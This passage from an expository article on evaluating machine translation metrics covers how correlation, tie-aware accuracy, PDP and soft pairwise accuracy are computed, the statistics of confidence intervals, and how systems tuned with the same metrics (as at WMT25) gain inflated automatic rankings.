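|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 1 | 2 |
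| Output-only | 3 | 11 |
| Source-only | 4 | 14 (last) |
| Reference-only | 5 | 14 (last) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 7 | 1 |
| COMET | 9 | 4 |
| BLEURT-20 | 10 | 4 |
| BLEU | 19 | 11 |

A scorer that had no access to the translations beat COMET, BLEURT-20 and a prompted GPT-4 on pooled correlation. WMT's organisers used this correlation in 2023 as one of their segment-level measures.

When scores for different inputs are pooled, a scorer can improve its agreement with human judgements by predicting which inputs are hard, for example by giving low scores to anything long or full of names. Suppose two systems, A and B, each translate an easy sentence and a hard one.

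| Sentence | System | Human score | Source-only scorer | Real metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 95 | 90 | 0.8 |
| Easy | B | 90 | 90 | 0.7 |
| Hard | A | 60 | 60 | 0.8 |
| Hard | B | 50 | 60 | 0.7 |

The real metric gives the better translation a higher score in both pairs, while the source-only scorer gives the two translations in each pair the same score. Yet across all four translations, the source-only scorer has a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores, and the real metric only 0.20.

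Perrella and colleagues suspect that trained metrics also exploit such cues. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores had a pooled correlation of 0.75 with the source-only scorer's but only 0.65 with human scores. This evidence is only suggestive, because XCOMET-Ensemble and the source-only scorer were trained on much the same data, and a good metric should also give lower scores to difficult sentences when their translations are worse.

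### Comparing only translations of the same source

The simplest repair is to average over source segments, as recent WMT evaluations do:

average correlation = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / M

Here r₁ is the correlation among the translations of the first segment, and M is the number of segments. Source-only and reference-only scorers now rank at the bottom, because they give every translation of a segment the same score.

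This repair doesn't fully deal with the output-only scorer, which still tied with BLEU. It also no longer tests whether a metric can tell a good translation of one text from a bad translation of another. Someone deciding whether a single translation is good enough to use needs to know that.

Correlations calculated separately for each segment also use few translations, often about a dozen. If all but one are perfect and the other has a trivial error, that error determines the segment's whole correlation. When either the metric or the human raters give every translation the same score, the correlation is undefined, and testers usually drop the segment from the average.

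Deutsch and colleagues raised the measured correlation of a leading metric, Metric-X, by rounding its scores into a few broad bands. The rounding produced ties on difficult segments, which then dropped out of the average. The same effect distorted an ordinary comparison between metrics. MaTESe, a metric that often gives tied scores, had a correlation of 0.281 and Metric-X had 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 segments and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 segments, Metric-X's correlation was higher, at 0.296.

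### Tie calibration

Unlike a correlation, the tie-aware accuracy that Deutsch and colleagues proposed is always defined:

accuracy = (C + T_both) / (C + D + T_human + T_metric + T_both)

C and D again count the pairs that the people and the metric put in the same order and in opposite orders. T_both counts pairs that both the people and the metric tie, and the other two terms count pairs that only one of them ties. Tie calibration tries different values of ε, the margin within which two metric scores count as tied, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy.

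Suppose people score three translations of a sentence 100, 100 and 90, and a metric scores them 0.92, 0.90 and 0.85. If only equal metric scores count as ties, the metric orders two pairs correctly but misses the tie, for an accuracy of 67%. Counting scores within 0.02 of each other as tied makes all three pairs correct. Widening that margin to 0.05 wrongly ties the second and third translations and brings the accuracy back to 67%.

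A high accuracy can still be little better than chance, because a scorer that calls every pair a tie gets credit for every human tie. The table compares the best metric in each of four WMT tests with whichever blind strategy does better, calling every pair a tie or guessing an order for every pair. The figures for the best metrics in 2023 and 2024 come from *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025).

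| Test | Pairs tied by people | Better blind strategy | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 24% | 38% | 54.3% |
| English to German, 2024 | 43% | 43% | 54.2% |
| English to German, 2022 | 53% | 53% | 60.5% |
| English to Spanish, 2024 | 68% | 68% | 68.9% |

In English to Spanish, people judged so many translations perfect that the best metric was less than one point more accurate than a scorer that called every pair of translations a tie. An accuracy of 69% here therefore represents far less skill than 54% elsewhere. Strong systems make this problem worse because their translations tie more often.

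Tie calibration also favours metrics with finely graded scores. Perrella and colleagues added tiny random numbers to the scores from GEMBA-MQM, which gives only a limited set of values. This broke ties at random and kept the order of unequal scores, so it added no information about quality. But when they removed all human ties from the test data, the noisy copy would have ranked second and the original second to last. Calibration could set the copy's margin to zero so that it predicted almost no ties, but it could not remove the ties already in the original's scores.

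Choosing the margin on separate data does not solve this, because metrics with finely graded scores then gain if the two datasets have similar shares of ties and lose if they don't. Those shares vary. In the Chinese-to-English data that Deutsch and colleagues examined, people gave tied scores to 23% of pairs in 2021 and about 41% in 2022, and a margin chosen for one year worked poorly in the other.

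### Pairwise Difference Pearson

Like pairwise accuracy for systems, tie-calibrated accuracy gives small and large differences the same weight. DiIanni and Deutsch propose a measure that takes the size of the difference into account. For every pair of translations of the same source, let d_h be the difference between their human scores and d_m the difference between their metric scores. Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) is the correlation between these differences over all the sources together:

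PDP = Σ(d_h × d_m) / √[Σd_h² × Σd_m²]

The formula doesn't subtract averages because each pair is counted in both directions, so the average difference is zero. In the example with an easy and a hard sentence, the human differences between A and B are 5 and 10, and the real metric's are both 0.1. The real metric's PDP is 1.5 / √(125 × 0.02), or 0.95. The source-only scorer's differences are all zero, and DiIanni and Deutsch assign a PDP of 0 in such cases.

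PDP was tested on WMT's 2024 data, which included Perrella and colleagues' blind scorers. The scorer that sees only the output should rank low among the 26 scorers in each test.

| Test | Average correlation per source | Tie-calibrated accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 11th | 6th | 16th |
| Japanese to Chinese | 22nd | 12th | 21st |
| English to Spanish | 11th | 10th | 7th |

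PDP ranked the output-only scorer lower than tie-calibrated accuracy did in two tests, but higher in English to Spanish. DiIanni and Deutsch consider the English-to-Spanish result less reliable because of the many ties, although ties are to be expected with strong systems. PDP also did better with human judgements, ranking two additional sets of human annotations first and second in the 2023 English-to-German data, whereas tie-calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth.

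Like any Pearson correlation, PDP is sensitive to extreme scores. DiIanni and Deutsch acknowledge this, and one of their experiments illustrates it. They used the human annotations to build artificial scorers that each detect a single kind of error perfectly. One of these detects only the 39 English-to-German translations that annotators found too garbled to mark for individual errors, and scores all the others equally. Its PDP was 0.459, higher than the 0.443 of XCOMET, the best real metric, even though it cannot rank two systems that never produce such garbled output. Its tie-calibrated accuracy was 43.1%, barely above the 42.9% of a scorer that calls everything a tie.

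## How certain is a measured agreement?

Every measured agreement comes from one set of inputs, one set of systems and one round of human ratings. Different inputs, systems or ratings would have given a somewhat different figure, and a confidence interval estimates how different. If researchers repeated the sampling many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true agreement, which is the agreement they would find with unlimited data of the same kind.

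The width of the confidence interval depends on whether the result is meant to hold only for new texts or also for new systems. A company choosing between systems it already has only needs to know whether the metric would rank them the same way on new texts. A researcher who recommends the metric for next year's systems needs an interval that also reflects chance in the choice of systems. That interval is usually much wider, because a test may have a thousand texts but only a dozen systems. Neither interval covers different kinds of text or system, such as medical texts when the test used news.

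### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates this variation by drawing new samples from the data already collected. The data can be arranged in a table with one row per input and one column per system, where each cell holds the human score and the metric score of one output.

1. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some inputs appear several times and others not at all.
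2. Average each system's scores over the drawn rows and calculate the agreement.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

This version resamples inputs by drawing rows. Drawing columns instead resamples systems, and drawing both rows and columns each time resamples both. This last method generally gives the widest interval because it includes chance variation in both inputs and systems.

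Resampling the systems in the opening section's invented four-system example shows how uncertain its correlation of 0.99 is. Four systems can be drawn with replacement in 256 ways, and 252 of these give a defined correlation. In 14 of those 252 draws, only A and B appear, and since the metric reverses those two, the correlation is −1. Another 70 draws contain only some other pair, and the correlation is exactly 1. Discarding 2.5% at each end removes about six results, so the 95% interval runs from −1 to 1, which is every possible value. The bootstrap is crude with so few systems, but we can clearly infer almost nothing about a fifth system from the 0.99.

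For larger groups, a standard approximation gives the interval directly. With r for the measured correlation and n for the number of systems, its ends are

tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))

Artanh stretches the correlation scale and tanh shrinks it back, which keeps the interval between −1 and 1. The formula assumes that the human and metric scores both follow bell curves.

| Measured correlation | 10 systems | 20 systems | 50 systems |
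|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 to 0.92 | 0.37 to 0.87 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.26 to 0.68 |

Bootstrapped confidence intervals for summarisation metrics are also wide. On three sets of human judgements, many newer metrics showed no significant improvement over ROUGE. BERTScore and QAEval, a metric based on answering questions about a summary, improved significantly on ROUGE only in some settings.

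The human ratings are a sample too. For *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) asked five raters to make about 450 choices between summaries of medical studies written by six systems. They then resampled each rater's choices 10,000 times and re-ranked the systems each time. The Spearman's correlation between the new rankings and the original averaged 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.20. So even a metric that matched these raters' true preferences exactly would typically score only about 0.72 in a study of this size.

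In the published rankings, BERTScore has a correlation of −0.2 with the human ranking, which is too low for noise in the human choices to explain. PIO-Overlap, which compares the patients, treatments and outcomes in two summaries, reaches 0.49. Noise could account for much of the gap between that and a perfect correlation, so PIO-Overlap isn't necessarily a weak metric.

### Ten systems and 45 pairs

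Pairwise accuracy is still limited by the shortage of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, but the pairs overlap, so one misjudged system can cause several errors. Suppose a metric orders nine systems exactly as people do but puts the tenth, which people like best, last. It gets all nine pairs that include this system wrong, so its accuracy is 36 out of 45, or 80%. Without that system, its accuracy would be 100%.

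Treating the pairs as 45 separate observations therefore makes the result look too certain. For an accuracy of 80%, the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 45), or about 6 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 68% to 92%. If the scores are normally distributed, accounting for the systems that pairs share raises the standard error to about 8.5 points and widens the interval to about 63% to 97%. The 45 pairs then give about as much precision as 22 independent ones. A bootstrap should resample whole systems and then form the pairs, not resample the pairs directly.

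### Comparing two metrics

When two metrics have scored the same outputs, a paired test makes better use of the data than the common practice of checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. An unusually easy set of items raises both metrics' agreement with human judgements, and a paired test accounts for this by using only the differences between the metrics.

When each verdict is simply right or wrong, researchers can compare two metrics with McNemar's test. Let b be the number of items that only the first metric gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. The test ignores items that both get right or both get wrong, because they don't show which metric is better. If the metrics were equally good, each remaining item would be equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is therefore the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly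 as b and c.

Sharma and colleagues used this test on HATS-en, their English speech recognition data, where 481 comparisons had a unanimous human verdict. The counts below follow from the percentages and p-values they report.

| Metrics compared | Only the first is right | Only the second is right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character error rate and word error rate | 58 | 6 | 0.000000000009 |
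| Best SemDist and character error rate | 22 | 14 | 0.243 |

Character error rate is clearly better than word error rate on these data. SemDist's lead of eight comparisons over character error rate is not significant, but this doesn't show that the two are equally good. If the ratio stayed at 22 to 14, roughly 1,200 unanimous comparisons would be enough to make the lead significant.

The lead may also be slightly inflated. Sharma and colleagues tried SemDist with many language models, layers and ways of combining word representations, then picked the version that did best on the same comparisons used to measure its lead. With so many versions, at least one was likely to do well by luck, and the p-value isn't adjusted for this.

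McNemar's test doesn't work for correlations or for pairwise accuracy over systems, because these don't give a right or wrong verdict on each input. Researchers use a permutation test instead. They put the two metrics' scores on a common scale, then swap the metrics' scores on each input with 50% probability. They recalculate the gap in agreement and repeat the shuffle, often 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

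Swapping by input tests whether the gap would hold on new inputs, and swapping by system tests whether it would hold for new systems. Since 2021, WMT has used a version that covers both. *PEAR* (2026), which introduces a metric that compares two translations directly, does the same.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Plain pairwise accuracy penalises a metric as much for misranking two nearly equal systems as for misranking two very different ones. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) to fix this.

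Each pair of systems, A and B, gets two p-values, one from the human scores and one from the metric's. The calculation for the human scores starts with the average by which A outscores B. Each shuffle then swaps the two systems' scores on each segment with probability one half and recalculates that average. The p-value is the share of 1,000 shuffles in which A's advantage is at least as large as the real one. The test is one-sided, so a p near 0 strongly favours A, a p near 1 strongly favours B, and a p of 0.5 favours neither.

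If p_human and p_metric are equal, the metric prefers the same system as people and is equally sure of it. The distance between them measures the disagreement, so the credit for a pair is one minus that distance:

SPA = average over all pairs of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

Swapping which system is called A turns each p into 1 − p and leaves the distance unchanged. Rounding every p to 0 or 1 turns the formula back into plain pairwise accuracy.

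| p_human | p_metric | Plain accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |

In the top row, human scores slightly favour A and metric scores slightly favour B. Both p-values are close to 0.5 and they differ by only 0.10, so SPA is 1 − 0.10, or 0.90. In the bottom two rows, the metric picks the right system but still loses marks, because SPA penalises an uncertain metric result when the human result is clear, and applies the same penalty in the reverse case.

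Thompson and colleagues tested SPA on six sets of translations from WMT's 2022 and 2023 competitions. Nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics, so they measured how much the ranking changed with less data. In all six sets, removing translation systems at random changed the ranking by SPA less than the ranking by plain accuracy. When they reduced the number of segments in the 2023 data, SPA had narrower 95% intervals than plain accuracy for the two leading metrics they examined.

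SPA also breaks the artificial ties that plain accuracy produces between metrics. The 2022 English-to-German data contain 14 systems, which make 91 pairs, so plain accuracy can take only 92 values. The 21 metrics shared 11 of these values, and five metrics had the same score. With SPA, all 21 had different scores, and the two metrics differed significantly in 163 of the 210 possible pairs, compared with 108 under plain accuracy. Over all six sets, SPA gave 31% more significant differences than plain accuracy on average.

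These tests show that SPA is steadier, but they don't show that it is better. The significance tests behind the 31% swapped scores by input and kept the systems fixed, so the gain in certainty applies to new texts but not to new systems. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that Pearson's correlation separated more pairs of metrics than SPA did in each of six WMT datasets, even though outliers can badly distort Pearson's correlation.

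WMT adopted SPA as its official system-level measure in 2024 and, according to *Hy-MT3*, still used it in 2026. The 2026 metrics competition at IWSLT, a speech translation conference, also uses it (*Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, 2026).

### Near-ties at the top

SPA treats near-ties more fairly than plain accuracy does, but a high SPA among nearly tied systems is weak evidence that a metric works. Suppose people can barely separate the strong systems, with a p_human of 0.45 for every pair. A metric that can't judge quality and gives every pair a p_metric of 0.5 would still have an SPA of 0.95, because 0.5 is so close to the human value.

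A scorer that produces pure noise can get an SPA of 0.67, although its plain accuracy would be about 0.5. If neither the people nor the scorer has a real preference, both p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the p-values are also unrelated, they differ by one third on average, and SPA is one minus that difference. An SPA of 0.67 might therefore reflect some skill when the systems clearly differ, but none when they are equally good.

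A metric could also detect a real difference that the human study was too small to confirm. With a p_human of 0.5 and a p_metric of 0.01, it would score 0.51, the same as a metric that is confidently wrong. Gao and colleagues call SPA a heuristic because a p-value is neither the size of a difference nor the probability that one system is better. A p-value also changes with the number of segments. If the average human difference stayed the same, four times as many segments could move p_human from 0.16 to 0.02, which would change the metric's SPA even if p_metric stayed the same.

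In a larger competition, a metric can score well on the easy pairs and still misrank the best systems. Suppose a metric matches human judgements perfectly on every pair among ten systems except the six pairs formed by the best four. If it reverses all six, with p-values of 0.99 where the human p-values are 0.01, it ranks the best four in reverse order, but its SPA is still (39 + 6 × 0.02) / 45, or 0.87.

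It would help to report SPA separately for the strongest systems, along with the number of system pairs that people could tell apart and the score a metric would get if it rated every system the same. A second set of human ratings can serve as an upper benchmark. The 2025 data of Lavie and colleagues contain two human judgements of each translation in most language pairs, so a tester can score one set against the other as if it were a metric.

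### When a metric beats a small human study

SPA and the other measures treat the human scores as the standard, but a small human study can be wrong about close systems. In WMT's 2020 competition, the human evaluation disagreed with most metrics about one pair of systems. The organisers evaluated the pair again by hand, and the second result favoured the metrics. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, explain how this can happen. (NLG is natural language generation, which includes translation and summarisation.)

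Wei and Jia define a system's true quality as the average rating it would get from unlimited human judgements. Human scores are unbiased under this definition, but they are noisy. In 2019, individual ratings on WMT's scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of about 29 points. Metric scores vary much less from one test set to another, but they are biased, so they may rank systems wrongly however large the test set is.

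The table shows estimates, based on that standard deviation, of how often a human study would pick the worse of two systems. The estimates assume that each system gets its own independent ratings.

| True difference | 100 judgements per system | 600 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 40% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 3 points | 23% | 4% | almost never |
| 10 points | 0.7% | almost never | almost never |

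Suppose system A is truly 3 points better than system B, and a metric overrates B by 2 points relative to A. With a large enough test set, the metric ranks A higher every time, while a human study with 100 judgements per system ranks B higher 23% of the time. But if A is only 1 point better, the same metric always ranks B higher, while the small study still ranks A higher 60% of the time. When two systems are close in quality, human studies are unreliable, but a smaller bias is also enough to reverse the metric's ranking. The metric is more reliable than the small study only if its bias for that pair is smaller than the difference in quality.

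The observed disagreement between people and a metric mixes these sources of error. For one pair of systems, let N be the probability that the human study picks the worse system and q the probability that the metric does. If their errors are independent, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = q(1 − N) + N(1 − q) = q + N(1 − 2q)

Now let V be the probability that the metric's verdict on a limited test set differs from the one it would settle on with unlimited outputs. If the settled verdict is right, q is V. If it is wrong, q is 1 − V, because only a lucky sample can make the metric right. Putting these together gives Wei and Jia's decomposition:

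disagreement = c₀ × noise + bias + c₁ × variance

Noise is N and variance is V. If the settled verdict is right, bias is 0 and c₁ is 1; if it is wrong, bias is 1 and c₁ is −1. The factor c₀ is 1 − 2q. For example, if N is 0.2, V is 0.1 and the settled verdict is right, the disagreement is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 26%. The metric would look 74% accurate even though it is right 90% of the time.

Wei and Jia estimated each part by bootstrapping WMT's translations into English from 2016 to 2019, which include 1,324 pairs of systems. The figures are percentages averaged over the pairs, and the last three columns add up to the total apart from rounding. BLEURT's figures cover only 2019, because its developers had trained it on the earlier years.

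| | Disagreement with the human verdict | From human noise | From bias | From metric variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 10.2 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| chrF | 12.4 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| BLEURT | 12.8 | 0.5 | 10.8 | 1.6 |
| BLEU | 14.1 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |

Most of the error is bias, so larger test sets would have reduced it only slightly. Even a scorer that always picked the better system would have disagreed with the human verdicts 4.7% of the time, because those verdicts are sometimes wrong. Wei and Jia recommend publishing this limit alongside the metrics' results.

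They then compared BERTScore's bias with the error of human studies of different sizes. BERTScore was as accurate as a human study with about 600 judgements per system, and larger studies were more accurate. WMT had collected between 1,312 and 5,612 judgements per system, so its own evaluations were large enough to be more accurate than the metric on average, but many smaller studies would not be.

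Better annotators would need fewer judgements to overtake BERTScore, but Wei and Jia found that even a simulated perfect annotator, who always gives a translation its long-run average score, needed about 300 to match it. This is because a sample of translations can still contain more of one system's good ones than of another's.

That makes small differences very expensive to confirm. With σ for the standard deviation of the scores and δ for the true difference, a common formula for the number of judgements needed per system is

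n = 2σ²(1.96 + 1.645)² / δ²

For the perfect annotator in 2019, the standard deviation (σ) was 19.3 points, so a 95% chance of detecting a 1-point difference at the 5% significance level takes nearly 10,000 judgements per system. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,100. Ordinary annotators would need about 2.2 times as many. The top five Chinese-to-English systems at WMT in 2019 were all within 3 points of each other.

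Judging both systems on the same texts reduces these numbers. In the six datasets Gao and colleagues examined, using different texts for each system increased the variance of the human comparison by 16% to 181% on average.

The evidence that metrics beat small human studies is stronger than the evidence that they beat people at comparing systems of similar quality. The figure of 600 is an average over easy and difficult pairs. Wei and Jia point out that, for close pairs, BERTScore showed significant differences in more than half of the cases where human judgements did not. But the human data for those pairs are too noisy to show whether BERTScore was right.

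For summaries, by contrast, no metric came close to the experts on SummEval at any number of judgements. The best one, a version of ROUGE, ended up with the wrong order for 29% of the 136 pairs in the main analysis. The advantage in translation also depends on treating WMT's annotators, a mixture of crowd workers and researchers, as unbiased. Wei and Jia acknowledge that professional translators may rank systems differently. If the WMT annotators consistently miss some errors, collecting more of their ratings makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it.

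### Combining people and metrics

Gao and colleagues avoid choosing between noisy people and biased metrics. Their method, based on a technique called prediction-powered inference, scores many segments with a metric and has people rate a small share of them. For two systems A and B, the estimated human difference is

estimate = λ × (average metric difference on unrated segments) + average of (human difference − λ × metric difference) on rated segments

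The second term corrects the metric's bias, and λ sets the metric's weight. Suppose λ is 1 and A leads by 1 point in the metric's scores on the unrated segments. On the rated segments, A leads by 3.5 points in the human scores and 1.5 in the metric's. The estimate is 1 + (3.5 − 1.5), or 3 points. It is lower than the human figure because A's metric lead is larger on the rated segments than on the unrated ones, which suggests that the rated segments happened to favour A.

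The method was tested on WMT data from 2022 to 2024, with 20 to 200 rated segments and 800 unrated ones. GEMBA, an LLM judge, gave very narrow 95% intervals when used without human ratings, but these contained the true difference in human ratings only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined GEMBA with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

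The amount of human work this saves depends on how strongly the metric's differences correlate with people's across segments. With many unrated segments, the fraction of ratings saved is approximately the square of that correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 saves 25% and 0.3 saves 9%. With few rated segments, the ordinary version of the significance test can find too many false differences, and Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test as a safer alternative.

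## Why do metrics favour the wrong strong systems?

In Wei and Jia's study, most of the disagreement between metrics and human judgements came from bias. Larger test sets don't remove this bias, and it matters most when systems are close in quality. Some biases also grow as systems improve or as developers learn to raise metric scores.

### Choosing the translation with the highest score

Many translation systems generate several candidate translations and use a metric to choose one. In reranking, a reference-free metric scores each candidate against the source, and the system keeps the best. Minimum Bayes risk decoding (MBR) looks for the candidate that most resembles the others, by using each candidate in turn as a stand-in reference:

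MBR score of a candidate = average metric score of that candidate against all the candidates

The system outputs the candidate with the highest average. An odd translation usually loses because few of the others resemble it.

People generally prefer the translations that these methods choose. But the methods also pick out translations that the metric happens to overrate. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality plus an independent error, both following bell curves, and let r be the metric's correlation with quality among the candidates for one source. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate then gives, on average,

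gain in quality = r² × gain in score

If r is 0.5, only a quarter of the gain in score is real. With 20 candidates, the winner scores about 1.9 standard deviations above the average candidate, and 1.4 of those are error. A rival system that doesn't use the metric to choose among candidates doesn't have its score inflated this way, so the metric no longer compares the two fairly.

Developers often deal with this by choosing translations with one metric and evaluating them with another. That works only if the two metrics make different mistakes. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.6, the second metric still repeats 60% of the overstatement.

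In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with Tower-v2, a translation model from Unbabel. MINT stands for metric interference, the use of the same or related metrics for both tuning and evaluation. For each English text, the model generated 20 Chinese candidates, and MBR selected one. The baseline is greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most likely next word or word piece at each step. Higher is better in every column.

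| How Tower-v2 chose its translation | COMET-22 | BLEURT | COMETKiwi-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 |

In one of the four language directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, using COMET-22 to choose translations raised the COMET-22 score by 1.16 points. On the conversion curve from *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, a difference that large should match people's preference more than 90% of the time. But BLEURT and chrF both fell, so that percentage doesn't apply here. The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because chrF also penalises good paraphrases. In the other three directions, all the neural metrics rose together. Their agreement is weaker evidence of better translations than it seems, because developers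 train these metrics on similar data and their errors are probably similar.

A metric can also influence a system when it is used to select the system's training data. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 examples that a metric selected from a pool of ten million. Each model scored best on the metric that selected its data. But most metrics scored the selected data higher than a random sample, so the distortion was milder than with MBR.

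Their remedy, MintAdjust, replaces the compromised score with a prediction of what COMET-22 would have given the tuned system's translations without the tuning. It bases this prediction on how COMET-22 scores normally relate to other metrics' scores, which it learns using translations from a system that did not choose its outputs with COMET-22. They tested it on WMT's 2024 competition, where a version of Tower-v2 that used MBR with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation.

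The adjustment left soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) unchanged at 0.828 over all pairs of systems that included Tower-v2. Over the pairs that matched Tower-v2 with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, it raised SPA from 0.678 to 0.685, barely above the 0.67 that random scores get when systems are equally good. Switching to MetricX instead gave 0.652, worse than keeping the compromised metric. The method also requires knowing which metric a developer used, and companies don't always publish this.

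Human ratings are a more reliable check. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses COMETKiwi-22 only to select translations and evaluates them with five other metrics. It also adds human ratings for English-to-Japanese translation.

### The automatic and human rankings of 2025

WMT's 2025 translation competition shows what tuning can do to a whole ranking. The organisers first published an automatic ranking, described by Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. For most language pairs, it averaged five metrics: MetricX-24, XCOMET-XL, CometKiwi-XL, and an LLM judge called GEMBA-ESA run with two different models, GPT-4.1 and Command A. To put the metrics on one scale, the organisers converted each system's score to

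(score − median score) / (best score − 25th percentile)

This stops one terrible system from compressing the good systems' scores into a narrow range. They then averaged the results and rescaled them so that the best system scores 1 and the worst of N systems scores N.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported the human ranking. Automatic metrics had ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated. People preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro overall, and it was in the top group for 14 pairs. The table shows some of the larger changes in rank and one case where the automatic leader nearly kept its place. Ranks include only the machine systems that people scored, and human scores run from 0 to 100.

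| Translation from English into | System | Automatic place | Human place | Human score | Best system's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | joint 12 | 3.2 | 77.0 |
| Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 10 | 1 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 7 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Japanese | In2x | 2 | 12 | 77.8 | 85.8 |
| Japanese | Mistral Medium | 10 | 3 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
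| Icelandic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 4 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Chinese | Claude 4 | 12 | 3 | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| Chinese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 2 | 88.2 | 88.4 |

Some neighbouring places are statistical ties, but the 14-point gap in Icelandic is not. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training may explain its fall. Its developers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, and based the reward on XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA. The automatic ranking included metrics closely related to both. In2x, which fell ten places in Japanese, used MBR.

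A system that uses a metric in this way can still be good. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best of the smaller open systems in ten language pairs, and human judges ranked Algharb, which used both MBR and reranking, first for English to Chinese. The metrics helped developers build these systems but could no longer measure how good they were.

Averaging five metrics was meant to limit this problem, but it reduces only the errors that the metrics don't share. Suppose each metric's error has a shared part with variance s and a separate part with variance e. The average of k metrics then has an error variance of s + e/k. If s and e are both 0.5, averaging five metrics reduces the error variance only from 1 to 0.6.

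Some older evidence suggests that automatic metrics agree with each other more than with people. Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, compared how metrics and people rank outputs for the same input, using nine datasets from four tasks. On average, two automatic metrics put 20% of pairs in opposite orders, compared with 35% for a metric and a human criterion. They recommend designing metrics to differ from existing ones as well as to match people. But a metric could easily differ by being wrong in a new way, so it would still need testing against human judgements. Their data predate LLM judges, which may make more distinctive errors.

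An automatic ranking can also hide mistakes when it is used to choose which systems people evaluate, because nobody learns how the excluded systems would have done. WMT reserved eight human-evaluation places per language pair for the best smaller open systems and filled the rest in order of automatic rank. In Egyptian Arabic, IRB-MT ranked only 22nd automatically and got in through a reserved place, but human evaluators ranked it sixth.

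### Fluent text in the wrong language

Tuning alone probably doesn't explain why Shy-hunyuan-MT's human score in Egyptian Arabic was as low as 3.2. Kocmi and colleagues noticed that systems tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in writing, instead of the Egyptian Arabic required. Many metrics receive the source and the translation but not the name of the target language, so they can't penalise this.

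The individual scores from the preliminary ranking support this explanation. XCOMET-XL gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.388 and GPT-4.1 0.265, and the other two trained metrics also put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead. The prompt for the LLM judges does name the target language. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the top five systems were the same five that people scored highest, though in a different order. But the judge put Shy-hunyuan-MT only nine points behind GPT-4.1, while people put it 74 points behind. When the scores were averaged, the three trained metrics outweighed the judges.

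Kanojia and colleagues had the same problem when they used metrics to select reference translations for WMT's 2026 competition. Their first selector combined the rankings from MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL. A language identifier flagged 154 of the selector's 3,277 choices as in the wrong language, but it had mistaken Indonesian for Malay in nine of them, so the real number was about 145. Most of the selector's errors came from three languages that have much less training data than their neighbours.

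| Target language | Documents | Selections in the wrong language | Language selected instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 198 | 63 | 50 Ukrainian, 13 Russian |
| Kazakh | 198 | 54 | 51 Russian |
| Armenian | 198 | 14 | 13 Russian |

In one case, the source was a film dialogue and the instruction specified Kazakh twice. A fluent Russian translation still scored best on all three metrics the researchers calculated, so it would have ranked first however the three were weighted. On MetricX, where lower is better, it scored 1.65, while the best Kazakh translation scored 2.58.

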